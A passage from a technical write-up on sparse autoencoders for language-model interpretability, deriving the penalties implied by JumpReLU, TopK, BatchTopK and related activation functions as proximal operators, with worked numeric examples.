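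If c is ½ or less, switching the latent off does not increase the average error, and the threshold keeps rising until it reaches inputs for which c is above ½. Atoms that point away from each other can instead lower the threshold, which is about 0.85√α when c = 1.2.

A threshold can also stop moving because there is no data near it. Suppose a latent's pre-activations are all below 0.2 or above 1.5. Any θ_i between those values gives the same codes, and the slope is zero throughout the gap because the density is zero there. The formula λ_i = θ_i²/2 could then give any value between 0.02 and 1.125, depending on where training left the threshold. In all these cases the implied penalty describes the activation function exactly, but α cannot be inferred from it, and a high λ_i need not mean that the training loss penalizes the latent especially heavily.

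### Slow thresholds and revised training methods

Thresholds trained this way can take a long time to move. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, the original method needs around 2 billion tokens, and the number of active latents barely falls for roughly the first billion, even with a larger sparsity coefficient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on 8 billion tokens, which was enough for their autoencoders to converge.

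Their starting values partly explain this. They train log θ_i, which keeps the threshold positive, and start every θ_i at 0.001 with a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵. Their optimizer, Adam, moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step on average, so raising a threshold a hundredfold takes at least ln(100)/(7 × 10⁻⁵), or about 66,000 steps. At 4,096 tokens per step, that is about 270 million tokens, and a latent whose window is empty in most batches needs more.

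Two other experiments fit this explanation. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) used JumpReLU in an adapter that steers a language model through sparse features. The thresholds began to train only at learning rates about a thousand times higher than the adapter's main weights could tolerate, and with limited tuning the adapter did no better than one with an ℓ1 penalty. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, follows the original procedure but sets both the initial thresholds and the bandwidth to 1.0. It reports good performance and few dead latents (latents that almost never fire). These values would not transfer directly to language-model activations, which differ in scale from the synthetic data, but the result suggests that the original defaults are part of the problem.

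Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the revised method that Anthropic uses. It replaces the count with the sum of tanh(4z_i‖d_i‖) and passes the straight-through gradient to all parameters, not only the thresholds. With atoms of length 1, a latent at 0.5 adds 0.96 and a latent at 1 adds 0.999, so the penalty is close to a count for all but weak activations. An extra small penalty on latents that do not fire greatly reduces the number of dead ones. The bandwidth is 2, for activations scaled to an average length of √d. With d = 2,304, the bandwidth is about 4% of the typical length, compared with 0.1% in the original method.

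In the post, the practitioner reports that this version responds promptly to the sparsity coefficient and works even in toy models, where they had never got the original to train. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the paper behind the post's experiments, uses the same setup. Neither Conerly and colleagues nor the practitioner isolated which change is responsible. In this version, the sparsity term reaches the encoder biases, so training can again lower them to switch latents off. The implied penalty may therefore be the mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ0 derived above, even though the activation function is still JumpReLU.

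Another variant aims for a chosen number of active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the count with

α(‖z‖₀/T − 1)²,

where T is the target. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains JumpReLU autoencoders to targets of 80 and 160, with the penalty coefficient fixed at 1 and the bandwidth at 0.001. This training penalty no longer has a constant price per latent. If n other latents are active, switching on one more changes it by α(2(n − T) + 1)/T². With α = 1 and T = 80, that is +0.0064 when 100 others are active and −0.0061 when 60 are, so on inputs with few active latents the loss rewards adding another. The trained thresholds still imply fixed prices θ_i²/2, which can reflect these varying rewards only on average.

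JumpReLU autoencoders trained to a target sparsity can still miss it. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added random noise before the JumpReLU while training to a target of 256 active latents. At the two highest noise levels, the autoencoders ended with 122 and 203 active latents because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, the count exceeded the target by 30%. TopK autoencoders in the same experiments kept their sparsity fixed.

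## TopK and projection onto nonnegative k-sparse vectors

The limit of k nonzero entries applies to the code as a whole, so the proof for TopK cannot treat one entry at a time. The problem is to minimize

½‖z − u‖² over all z ≥ 0 with ‖z‖₀ ≤ k.

Its solution is the allowed code closest to u, which is the projection of u onto the nonnegative k-sparse vectors (those with at most k nonzero entries).

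First fix a set S of k latents that may be nonzero. Every entry outside S is zero and adds u_i² to the squared distance ‖z − u‖². Inside S we can choose each entry separately, and the nonnegative number closest to u_i is max(u_i, 0). A positive u_i in S then adds nothing to the squared distance, while a negative one still adds u_i². The best code for this S therefore has squared distance

‖u‖² − (sum of max(u_i, 0)² over i in S).

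The distance is smallest when the subtracted sum is largest, so S should contain the k largest positive entries, or all the positive entries if there are fewer than k. The resulting code is the TopK output.

For the example vector u = (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −2.0), ‖u‖² is 14.60. With k = 1, keeping the 3.0 leaves a squared distance of 5.60, while keeping the 1.2 would leave 13.16. With k = 2, keeping the 3.0 and the 1.2 leaves 4.16. Selecting by magnitude would instead pick the 3.0 and the −2.0, but the constraint z ≥ 0 would set the −2.0 to zero, so the squared distance would stay at 5.60.

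Zhu and colleagues also fix the support first. *Regularity Properties of Non-Negative Sparsity Sets* (Tam, 2016) instead shows that setting the negative entries to zero does not change the projection, and then keeps the largest remaining entries. *First-order optimization on stratified sets* (2023) turns this into an algorithm that deletes the negative entries and then the smallest positive ones until k are left. It mistakenly gives the distance to the set as the sum of the absolute values of the deleted entries. For k = 1 that sum is 3.6, but the distance is √5.60, or about 2.37.

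### Ties and inputs with few positive entries

When two positive entries tie for last place, more than one code is closest. For u = (3.0, 1.2, 1.2, −2.0) and k = 2, both (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) and (3.0, 0, 1.2, 0) have a squared distance of 5.44. Tam's projection is the set of all the closest codes, while Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping the entry with the smaller index. Either choice minimizes the objective, so TopK remains a proximal operator, as JumpReLU does at its threshold.

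Exact ties are rare, but the TopK output jumps where they occur. With k = 2, the vector (3.0, 1.21, 1.20, −2.0) gives (3.0, 1.21, 0, 0). Swapping its two middle entries moves the input by only 0.014, but the output becomes (3.0, 0, 1.21, 0), which is 1.71 away. A TopK code jumps when two latents change places in the ranking, rather than when one latent crosses its own threshold as in JumpReLU. As with JumpReLU, the jump means the penalty cannot be convex.

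The ReLU inside TopK matters only when fewer than k entries are positive. For u = (3.0, −0.5, −1.0, −2.0) and k = 2, the two largest entries are 3.0 and −0.5. Without the ReLU, the code would be (3.0, −0.5, 0, 0), which violates the nonnegativity constraint. With it, the code is (3.0, 0, 0, 0), which has only one active latent. Gao and colleagues include the ReLU in their implementation but report that the training curves are indistinguishable without it, because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive for reasonable values of k. In practice, a TopK code nearly always has exactly k active latents, although the implied penalty allows fewer.

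### The shape of the constraint set

With three latents and k = 1, the allowed codes form the positive halves of the three coordinate axes. With k = 2, they form the three quarter-planes between pairs of these half-axes. In general, the allowed codes form the union of the k-dimensional faces of the nonnegative orthant (the set of all vectors without negative entries), with one face for each choice of k latents.

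Each face is convex, but their union is not unless k = m. For example, with k = 1, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is not because it has two nonzero entries.

For 12,288 latents and k = 32, there are about 10⁹⁵ faces. TopK can still find the closest one by sorting, because each latent's contribution to the squared distance depends only on its own pre-activation. The full sparse-coding problem in x has no such shortcut in general, because when atoms overlap, how much a latent improves the reconstruction depends on which others are active.

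*First-order optimization on stratified sets* divides the constraint set into layers by the number of nonzero entries. The layer with exactly i nonzero entries is a smooth i-dimensional surface. Tam proves that the projection is unique for all vectors near a given code only if that code has exactly k nonzero entries. For example, with k = 2, every vector within 0.6 of (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) has a unique projection with the same support. But (3.0, 0, 0, 0) lies where several faces meet, and the nearby vector (3.0, 0.001, 0.001, 0) has two projections because its second and third entries are tied.

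The set also contains every positive multiple of each of its members, so doubling the pre-activations u doubles the TopK code and leaves its support unchanged. In contrast, JumpReLU with θ = 1 maps (0.9, 0.3) to (0, 0) but maps the doubled vector (1.8, 0.6) to (1.8, 0). The number of active latents can depend on the overall size of the pre-activations under JumpReLU, but not under TopK.

There is a matching picture in the space of activation vectors. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, divide that space into regions according to which k latents have the largest pre-activations. On each region the autoencoder is a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant). If w_i is column i of the encoder matrix W, then

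‖x − w_i‖² − (‖w_i‖² + 2b_e,i) = ‖x‖² − 2u_i.

TopK selects the k columns closest to x, after a fixed correction to each squared distance. With k = 1, this resembles k-means, except that the code also includes the selected latent's activation.

### Why no penalty on individual latents gives TopK

The implied penalties of shifted ReLU and JumpReLU are sums with one term per latent, so they penalize each latent separately. TopK's implied penalty cannot be a sum of this kind, even one with a different term for each latent, because TopK compares the latents with each other.

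With k = 1, TopK sets the second entry of (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −2.0) to zero but keeps the second entry of (1.0, 1.2, 0.4, −2.0). A penalty on the second latent alone could produce both results only if keeping 1.2 and setting it to zero were equally good minimizers. The same tie would be needed for every second entry between 1.0 and 3.0, and no single penalty produces ties over that whole range.

Activating latent i adds λ_i to JumpReLU's implied penalty, regardless of how many other latents are active. Under TopK's implied penalty, activating another latent adds nothing if fewer than k are active, but makes the penalty infinite if k already are.

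### TopK as a threshold that depends on the input

For any single input without a tie, JumpReLU gives the same code as TopK if its threshold is above the (k+1)-th largest entry and no higher than the k-th largest. If fewer than k entries are positive, any positive threshold up to the smallest positive entry works. For the example vector with k = 2, the threshold can be anywhere above 0.4 and up to 1.2. Since λ = θ²/2, the corresponding ℓ0 weight is above 0.08 and at most 0.72.

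Tam's decomposition lemma gives a test for whether a code z is a projection of u. It is one if z is nonnegative and k-sparse, no position is nonzero in both z and the remainder u − z, and the k-th largest entry of z is at least as large as every entry of the remainder.

Changing one entry shows where a fixed threshold and a fixed number of latents part ways:

| Pre-activations u | JumpReLU, θ = 1 | TopK, k = 2 |
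|---|---|---|
| (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −2.0) | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| (3.0, 0.8, 0.4, −2.0) | (3.0, 0, 0, 0) | (3.0, 0.8, 0, 0) |

With θ = 1, each active latent adds a penalty of λ = 0.5. Keeping the 0.8 would reduce the squared term by only 0.32, so JumpReLU sets it to zero. TopK keeps it because a second active latent adds no penalty. A threshold of 0.7 would match TopK on both inputs, but it would keep three entries of (3.0, 1.2, 1.1, −2.0), where TopK keeps two. No fixed threshold matches TopK on all three vectors, because it would have to be above 1.1 to remove the 1.1 and at most 0.8 to keep the 0.8.

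Gao and colleagues tested whether the two activation functions are interchangeable after training. In autoencoders trained with TopK, they replaced TopK with JumpReLU, using the same fixed threshold for every latent. JumpReLU matched TopK's reconstruction error at the same sparsity when the average number of active latents was below the training value of k, but had higher error when the average was above it.

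When Gao and colleagues kept TopK but raised k after training, the reconstruction error kept falling until k was slightly above its training value, then rose substantially. They interpret this as overfitting to k. The same overfitting may cause errors with a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary, so some inputs activate far more latents than the decoder was trained for.

Training on several values of k at once removes the problem. The Multi-TopK loss adds one eighth of the reconstruction loss at 4k to the loss at k. With this loss, the TopK and JumpReLU curves nearly coincide, but the error at k itself is slightly higher.

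For ReLU autoencoders, the two curves coincide without this change. Gao and colleagues also found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak ℓ1 penalty and applying TopK or JumpReLU afterward is sometimes better than reaching the same sparsity with a stronger penalty. This is consistent with the earlier account of shrinkage.

### From k-sparse autoencoders to language models

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the method for image data, including handwritten digits and photographs of toys. Their encoder had tied weights and no ReLU, so selecting the k largest hidden units was its only nonlinear step. They proposed finding those units by sorting or by adjusting thresholds until k units remained, which is the input-dependent threshold described above. The sparse-coding problem they started from allows negative codes, so it would call for selecting by magnitude,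 as AbsTopK later did, but they selected the largest values.

Makhzani and Frey also connected the encoder to a sparse-coding algorithm, iterative thresholding with inversion, more than a decade before Zhu and colleagues. The algorithm alternates between selecting the k largest entries of z + Dᵀ(x − Dz) and finding the values for those latents that best reconstruct x. Starting from z = 0, it first selects the k largest entries of Dᵀx, as a tied TopK encoder does. Makhzani and Frey replace the second step with gradient descent on the weights.

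They prove that this first selection can be enough to find the right atoms. Suppose x is an exact combination of k unit-length atoms with positive weights, and let μ be the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms in the dictionary. Then the k largest entries of Dᵀx correspond to those k atoms if kμ is at most half the ratio of the smallest weight to the largest.

This condition is too strict for typical language-model dictionaries. Even with equal weights, k = 32 requires μ to be at most 0.016. For 12,288 atoms in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the Welch bound puts μ at 0.035 or more, so the guarantee cannot extend beyond k = 14. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a TopK encoder may still select the right latents for most inputs.

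A latent that never ranks among the k largest receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it can stay inactive permanently. Makhzani and Frey encountered this problem and addressed it by starting with a large k, such as 100, and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training.

Gao and colleagues faced the same problem when they applied TopK to GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. In their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

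Gao and colleagues define the TopK encoder without an encoder bias. This matters for the implied penalty because a bias in a tied encoder could act as an implicit ℓ1 penalty, as it can with JumpReLU. Omitting the bias rules out this kind of shrinkage in a tied encoder. In their comparison, training without it converged slightly more slowly but showed no difference in final error.

Gao and colleagues list the fixed number of latents per token as a limitation. They write that it is probably suboptimal and that the constraint would ideally apply to the average number per token.

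### BatchTopK

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the per-input limit by keeping the nk largest pre-activations across a batch of n inputs and setting the rest to zero. If we stack the n pre-activation vectors into one long vector, this is the TopK projection with nk in place of k. The same proof applies, again with a ReLU in case fewer than nk entries are positive.

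Suppose a batch contains (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −2.0) and (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, −1.0), and k = 2. TopK keeps the two largest entries of each, for a total squared distance of 4.16 + 1.01 = 5.17. BatchTopK keeps the four largest entries overall (3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4). The first input now has three active latents and the second has one, and the total falls to 4.00 + 1.10 = 5.10. For the same pre-activations and average k, BatchTopK can never give a larger total than TopK, because its shared budget also allows k entries per input.

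Only the total nk has to be a whole number, so k can be a fraction. *Sparse but Wrong* sets k to 1.8 in a toy model with an average of two active features, and even this small shortfall makes latents mix correlated features.

In one autoencoder that Bussmann and colleagues examined, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. The inputs with very few active latents were mostly the start-of-text marker, which carries little information. But sharing the budget of active latents across a batch also makes the selection depend on each input's scale, unlike in TopK. If one input's pre-activations double while the rest of the batch stays the same, more of its latents can be selected, leaving fewer for the other inputs.

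BatchTopK makes an input's code depend on the rest of its batch, which is awkward for analysing a single input. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it after training with JumpReLU, using a single threshold θ for all latents. They set θ to the average, over several batches, of the smallest positive activation that BatchTopK keeps.

In the example, the smallest surviving activation is 0.4. If it were 0.6 in a second batch, θ would be 0.5, and the first input would have two active latents instead of three. But with the 4,096 inputs per batch that Bussmann and colleagues used and k = 32, each batch keeps 131,072 activations, so the cutoff should barely change from one batch to the next.

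The conversion also changes the implied penalty. During training, the penalty is a limit on the total number of active latents in the batch. Afterward, it is a nonnegative ℓ0 penalty with the same weight for every latent, whereas an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder has a separate weight for each. The average number of active latents is then no longer fixed at k, so it can drift if new inputs differ from the training data.

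Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 and 64. At a fixed dictionary size, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than the other two on both models. On Gemma, however, it preserved the language model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at k = 16. The comparison may also understate JumpReLU's performance, because all the autoencoders trained on 1 billion tokens, about half of what the original JumpReLU method needs by the practitioner's estimate given earlier.

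## Testing other activations, and how far an activation fixes its penalty

The proofs for shifted ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK start from a penalty and derive the activation function. Someone designing a new autoencoder usually starts from the activation function, which may not correspond to any penalty. Gribonval and Nikolova provide a test for this and a formula that recovers the penalty if there is one.

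### The test

A subgradient of a convex function ψ at a point u is the slope of a plane that touches the graph of ψ at u and lies nowhere above it. Where ψ is smooth, its only subgradient is the gradient, but at a kink it has many. For example, the subgradients of the absolute value at 0 are all the slopes from −1 to 1. A function f is the proximal operator of some penalty, convex or not, exactly when some convex function ψ has f(u) as a subgradient at every u.

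Expanding the square shows why proximal operators have this property. Minimizing ½‖z − u‖² + r(z) over z is the same as maximizing

u·z − ½‖z‖² − r(z).

Let ψ(u) be the maximum. For each fixed z, the expression is a plane in u with slope z, so ψ is the upper envelope of a family of planes and is therefore convex. The maximizing z is the slope of the plane that touches ψ at u. Gribonval and Nikolova also prove the converse.

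In one dimension, f passes the test exactly when it is nondecreasing. The SiLU function u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), common in language models, fails because it falls from −0.14 at u = −3 to −0.27 at u = −1.

A smooth function of several variables corresponds to a penalty exactly when its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂f_i/∂u_j, is symmetric and positive semidefinite everywhere. Symmetry means that raising u₂ changes the first output at the same rate as raising u₁ changes the second. Gribonval and Nikolova use this condition to show that "social" shrinkage rules, which shrink a coefficient less when its neighbours are large, have no corresponding penalty unless the neighbourhoods form separate groups.

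Functions with jumps need the general test. A quick way to show that a function fails it is to find two inputs u and v for which (f(u) − f(v))·(u − v) is negative, because this product is never negative when f(u) and f(v) are subgradients of a convex function at u and v.

The condition on the activation is stricter if its penalty must be convex with a minimum at 0. *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2018) considers activation functions that never decrease, never put two outputs further apart than their inputs, and map 0 to 0. These are exactly the one-dimensional proximal operators of such penalties. ReLU, tanh and shifted ReLU with λ ≥ 0 meet the condition, but JumpReLU fails it because of its jump. Shifted ReLU with λ = −0.2 also fails, because it maps 0 to 0.2. Its penalty, −0.2z, is still convex but doesn't have a minimum at 0.

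### Recovering the penalty

To recover a penalty, first find ψ by integrating f. Rearranging the definition of ψ then gives, for each output z = f(u),

r(z) = u·z − ½‖z‖² − ψ(u).

In one dimension, where f is smooth and strictly increasing, this simplifies to r′(z) = u − z. The slope of the penalty is the amount the activation function subtracts from its input, which is always λ for an active latent under shifted ReLU.

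For JumpReLU, ψ is 0 up to θ and (u² − θ²)/2 above it. The formula gives r(0) = 0. For z ≥ θ, where u = z, it gives

r(z) = z² − ½z² − ½(z² − θ²) = θ²/2,

which is the ℓ0 weight from the earlier proof.

For TopK, ψ is half the sum of the k largest squared positive parts of u. For a fixed set S of k latents, half the sum of max(u_i, 0)² over S is convex, and its gradient keeps the positive entries in S and sets everything else to zero. ψ is the maximum of these functions over all S, so it is convex too. TopK outputs the gradient for a set that attains the maximum, which is a subgradient of ψ. Since u·z = ‖z‖² and ψ(u) = ½‖z‖², the formula gives r(z) = 0 for every code that TopK can output.

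The formula also shows what happens when someone corrects shrinkage by multiplying each latent by a factor C > 1, as Wright and Sharkey did. The function C·max(u − λ, 0) is nondecreasing, so it passes the test, and its penalty for z ≥ 0 is

λz − (1 − 1/C)z²/2.

Gribonval and Nikolova work through the two-sided version with λ = 1. With C = 2, the penalty is z − z²/4, which peaks at z = 2 and is negative beyond z = 4. Multiplying the atom by C instead gives the same reconstruction but leaves the latent and its ℓ1 penalty unchanged. The implied penalty therefore depends on how we divide the scale between latents and atoms.

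### Different penalties with the same activation

The formula determines r only at codes that the activation function can output. Shifted ReLU can output every nonnegative number, so its penalty is λz up to an added constant. The constraint z ≥ 0 is also required, because if z = −1 had a finite penalty P, it would give a lower objective value than z = 0 for every u below −(P + ½).

JumpReLU never outputs a value between 0 and θ, which leaves the penalty there partly open. The ℓ0 penalty assigns θ²/2 to these values. Another choice is

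θz − z²/2 for 0 ≤ z ≤ θ, and θ²/2 for z > θ.

With θ = 1, the objective for z between 0 and 1 becomes ½u² + (1 − u)z. For u = 0.8 it rises with z, so the minimizer is 0. For u = 1.2 it falls until z = 1, and the overall minimizer is 1.2. The two penalties give the same output for every u except u = θ, where the second makes every z from 0 to θ a minimizer. The second penalty is the smallest that works, but it can take any larger values between 0 and θ, including +∞, and still work.

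The TopK activation also doesn't fully determine its penalty on codes with more than k active latents. For k = 1, replacing the infinite penalty on such codes with a finite one, the sum of z_i z_j over all pairs of latents, gives the same activation function. In the example vector (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −2.0), with the first latent at 3.0, raising the second from 0 to 0.1 lowers the squared term by 0.115 but adds 0.3 to the penalty.

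For larger k, a result in *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k* (Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar penalty when codes may have either sign. This penalty is half the difference between the squared k-support norm and the squared length of z. The k-support norm's unit ball is the smallest convex set containing all k-sparse vectors of length 1. For k = 1, the k-support norm is the ℓ1 norm.

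These choices do not affect the encoder, but they can change the solution of the full sparse-coding problem. Suppose θ = 1 and there is a single atom of length √2, whose inner product with x − b is 1.6. Apart from a constant, the reconstruction term is z² − 1.6z. The best code is 0.8 with the ℓ0 penalty, 0.6 with the smallest penalty, and 1.0 with a penalty that is infinite between 0 and 1. Anyone who measures an encoder gap for JumpReLU therefore has to specify the penalty on values that JumpReLU never outputs.

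The step of θ²/2 between inactive and active codes is fixed as long as u can take every real value. Gribonval and Nikolova show that if u skips an interval, the penalties on either side of the gap can shift relative to each other, as happened with the earlier latent that had no pre-activations between 0.2 and 1.5.

The penalty also depends on the squared distance in the definition of the proximal operator. For a given input, the minimizer depends only on the sum ½‖z‖² + r(z), which we could split differently into a distance term and a penalty. *A Bregman Proximal Viewpoint on Neural Operators* builds network layers from other divergences, including one whose gradient is the inverse of the activation function. For sparse autoencoders, the proximal gradient derivation uses the squared distance, which fixes the split.

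### A penalty need not describe a prior

If the noise is Gaussian, adding the negative logarithm of a prior probability to a suitably scaled squared error makes the minimizer the most probable code. *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* argues that reading a penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior is only one of several acceptable Bayesian interpretations. Under that reading, an ℓ1 penalty would mean that activations follow an exponential distribution, and a high ℓ0 weight would mean that a latent is rare.

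Under Gaussian noise, the posterior mean (the average of the possible values, weighted by their probability given the observation) is also a proximal operator, whatever the prior (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018, *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators*). Its penalty differs from the negative log-prior unless the prior is Gaussian.

For example, suppose a feature is equally likely to be absent or present at strength 2, and the noise has variance 1. The posterior mean is 2/(1 + e^(2−2u)), which increases with u and equals 1 at u = 1. The penalty implied by using this function as the activation is therefore finite at z = 1, although that value has zero probability under the prior.

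The posterior mean under Gaussian noise is always smooth, so shifted ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK cannot be posterior means for any prior. An ℓ1 penalty can also be a poor choice even when the signal follows the Laplace prior that the penalty supposedly implies. Gribonval and Nikolova cite a result on recovering such signals from few measurements, in which the ℓ1 penalty did worse than a quadratic one when there was little noise. So a high JumpReLU threshold is not by itself evidence that a feature is rare.

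### Results for other activations

| Activation | Proximal operator? | Implied penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ProLU with bias b_i < 0 | Yes | b_i²/2 for each active latent, with z ≥ 0 |
| Gated, shared weights | Yes | Same form as JumpReLU |
| Gated, separate weights | No | None |
| Softplus | Yes | Convex and decreasing in z |
| Sparsemax | Yes | 0 if z ≥ 0 and its entries sum to 1, otherwise +∞ |
| AbsTopK | Yes | 0 if ‖z‖₀ ≤ k, otherwise +∞ |
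| TopK without its ReLU | No | None |

**ProLU** outputs u_i if both u_i and u_i + b_i are positive, and 0 otherwise. A negative b_i makes it a JumpReLU with threshold −b_i, while a positive b_i makes it a plain ReLU. ProLU autoencoders train with an ℓ1 term, so their training penalty differs from the one the activation implies.

**Gated autoencoders** with shared weights pass the test because, as noted earlier, they are equivalent to JumpReLU autoencoders.

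If a latent's gate and its value u_i use different directions, some small change in x opens the gate while lowering u_i. For example, u_i might fall from 1.01 to 1.00 as the output jumps from 0 to 1.00. This latent then contributes −0.01 to (f(u) − f(v))·(u − v). Latents whose gates do not switch contribute only terms proportional to the square of the step, so the total is negative for a small enough step. A negative total rules out every penalty, including those that couple latents.

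**Softplus**, ln(1 + eᵘ), is a smooth version of ReLU that passes the test. It always increases, with a slope below 1, so its penalty is convex. But the penalty's slope is u − z = ln(1 − e⁻ᶻ), which is negative for every z > 0 and tends to −∞ as z approaches 0. Softplus is therefore unsuitable for sparse codes, because its penalty decreases as z grows, fastest when z is small, and it never outputs an exact zero.

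**Sparsemax** projects u onto the vectors with nonnegative entries that sum to 1. It subtracts a common amount τ from every entry and sets negative results to zero, like a ReLU with a shift that depends on the input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use it in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* so that each input determines its own number of active latents. That number also depends on the scale of u. Sparsemax maps the example vector (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −2.0) to (1, 0, 0, 0), with one active latent, but dividing the vector by 4 gives (0.7, 0.25, 0.05, 0), with three. In JumpReLU, by contrast, shrinking u can only switch latents off.

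Hindupur and colleagues apply sparsemax to −c‖x − w_i‖², where w_i is a learned prototype and c > 0. Expanding the square gives 2c w_i·x − c‖w_i‖² − c‖x‖². The last term is the same for every latent, so it drops out, because adding the same constant to every input doesn't change sparsemax's output. Their encoder is therefore an ordinary affine map, with weights 2c w_i and biases −c‖w_i‖², followed by sparsemax.

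**AbsTopK** keeps the k entries of largest magnitude, whatever their sign. Zhu and colleagues derive it by dropping the nonnegativity constraint from TopK's implied penalty. AbsTopK's ψ is half the sum of the k largest squares, and *Iterative Regularization with k-support Norm* (2024) derives the subgradients of this function. For the example vector with k = 2, AbsTopK outputs (3.0, 0, 0, −2.0). Its squared distance from the input is 1.60, compared with 4.16 for TopK.

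If TopK drops its ReLU but still selects the k largest values, no penalty gives the resulting function. With k = 1, the function maps (−1.0, −1.1) to (−1.0, 0) and (−1.1, −1.0) to (0, −1.0). The inner product of the input difference and the output difference is −0.2, but it would have to be nonnegative for a penalty to exist. The function agrees with TopK whenever at least k entries are positive, which Gao and colleagues found to be almost always the case.

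### Projections as an alternative description

The projections that Hindupur and colleagues use to describe ReLU, TopK and sparsemax correspond to penalties that take only the values 0 and +∞. JumpReLU is not a projection of this kind, because with θ = 1 it maps 0.9 to 0, although 1.0 is also a possible output and is much closer.

They instead write JumpReLU as

ReLU(u − θ) + θH(u − θ),

where H is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. H is also a projection, since it maps its input plus ½ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The sum agrees with the proximal account. The first term is the slope of ½max(u − θ, 0)², and the second is a subgradient of θ·max(u − θ, 0). For u > θ, these two convex functions add up to (u² − θ²)/2, which is the ψ found above. But the ℓ0 weight θ²/2 appears only after applying the recovery formula to the sum, so the decomposition alone does not reveal it.

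The projection account keeps the encoder's problem separate from the training loss. Its outer problem minimizes reconstruction error plus a training penalty, while its inner problem describes the encoder. Zhu and colleagues write the same penalty λR in both problems, but allow its weight to differ between the two in practice.

Hindupur and colleagues then compare each latent's receptive field, the set of inputs x that activate it. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK, it is a union of pyramid-shaped regions, because latents compete to be active. JumpReLU therefore has the same kind of receptive field as ReLU, even though its implied penalty groups it with TopK. A receptive field doesn't include how strongly a latent fires, so a shifted ReLU and a JumpReLU can have the same one even though only the shifted ReLU shrinks its outputs.

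## The factorization that each penalty targets

An implied penalty describes what the activation function does to a single vector of pre-activations. If we put the same penalty into the sparse-coding problem and optimize the dictionary along with the codes, we get dictionary learning, a matrix factorization problem for the whole dataset. Zhu and colleagues derive the encoder from this problem.

As before, the columns of X are the activation vectors and the columns of Z are their codes. The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

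| Activation | Minimize over D, b and Z ≥ 0 | Further restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted ReLU | ½‖X − DZ − b‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of Z) | every atom has length 1 |
| JumpReLU | ½‖X − DZ − b‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries of Z) | none |
| TopK | ½‖X − DZ − b‖² | at most k nonzero entries in each column of Z |

Each of the three objectives defines the best dictionary and codes under its penalty, and none contains an encoder. A trained autoencoder can only approximate this optimum.

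### Older versions of the three problems

Without its sparsity term (λ = 0 for a plain ReLU), each objective becomes the semi-nonnegative factorization of Ding and colleagues, apart from the bias b. Gillis and Kumar (2014) tighten the earlier result about d + 1 atoms in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They prove that if the data matrix has rank r, r + 1 atoms are enough for an exact factorization, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time. With fewer atoms, finding the best approximation is NP-hard, even for a single atom, and sometimes no best approximation exists. Sparse autoencoders have many more than r + 1 atoms, so they fall in the polynomial-time case.

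Hoyer added the ℓ1 penalty in *Non-negative sparse coding*. His objective is the one in the first row of the table with b removed, except that he also required the data and the atoms to be nonnegative. For a fixed dictionary, this problem is convex, so any local minimum is global.

Peharz, Stark and Pernkopf, in *Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using ℓ0-Constraints*, instead limited each code to a fixed number of nonzero entries, as TopK does. They also kept the data and atoms nonnegative. Choosing which atoms to use is NP-hard, but once they are chosen, nonnegative least squares gives the values of the nonzero entries.

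Peharz and colleagues built on Aharon and colleagues' nonnegative version of the K-SVD algorithm, which first solves an ℓ1 problem, then keeps the largest coefficients and refits their values. Gao and colleagues similarly applied TopK to trained ReLU autoencoders, but did not refit the values.

TopK sets the same limit on active latents for every input, which is a strong assumption. Hindupur and colleagues point out that this treats all concepts as having the same dimension, although some seem to need more than one direction. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents for such concepts and fewer for others.

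Hyperspectral image analysis has the same difficulty, because each pixel mixes the spectra of an unknown number of materials. Nadisic, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Matrix-wise ℓ0-constrained Sparse Nonnegative Least Squares*, therefore limited the total number of nonzero entries in Z and let the number per column vary. Their method computes each column's error at every sparsity level, then assigns the nonzero entries to the columns where they reduce the error most. BatchTopK targets the same problem, with a batch in place of the whole image. *Generalized Geometry Block Proximal Linearized Method for Multiblock Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Optimization* (2026) also sets total limits, one for the codes and one for the atoms.

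Unlike most of these earlier methods, sparse autoencoders allow D to have negative entries. Two nonnegative atoms are never more than 90° apart, so adding them with positive weights cannot cancel much of either. When negative entries are allowed, atoms can nearly cancel, which affects the ℓ1 and ℓ0 penalties very differently.

### Scale

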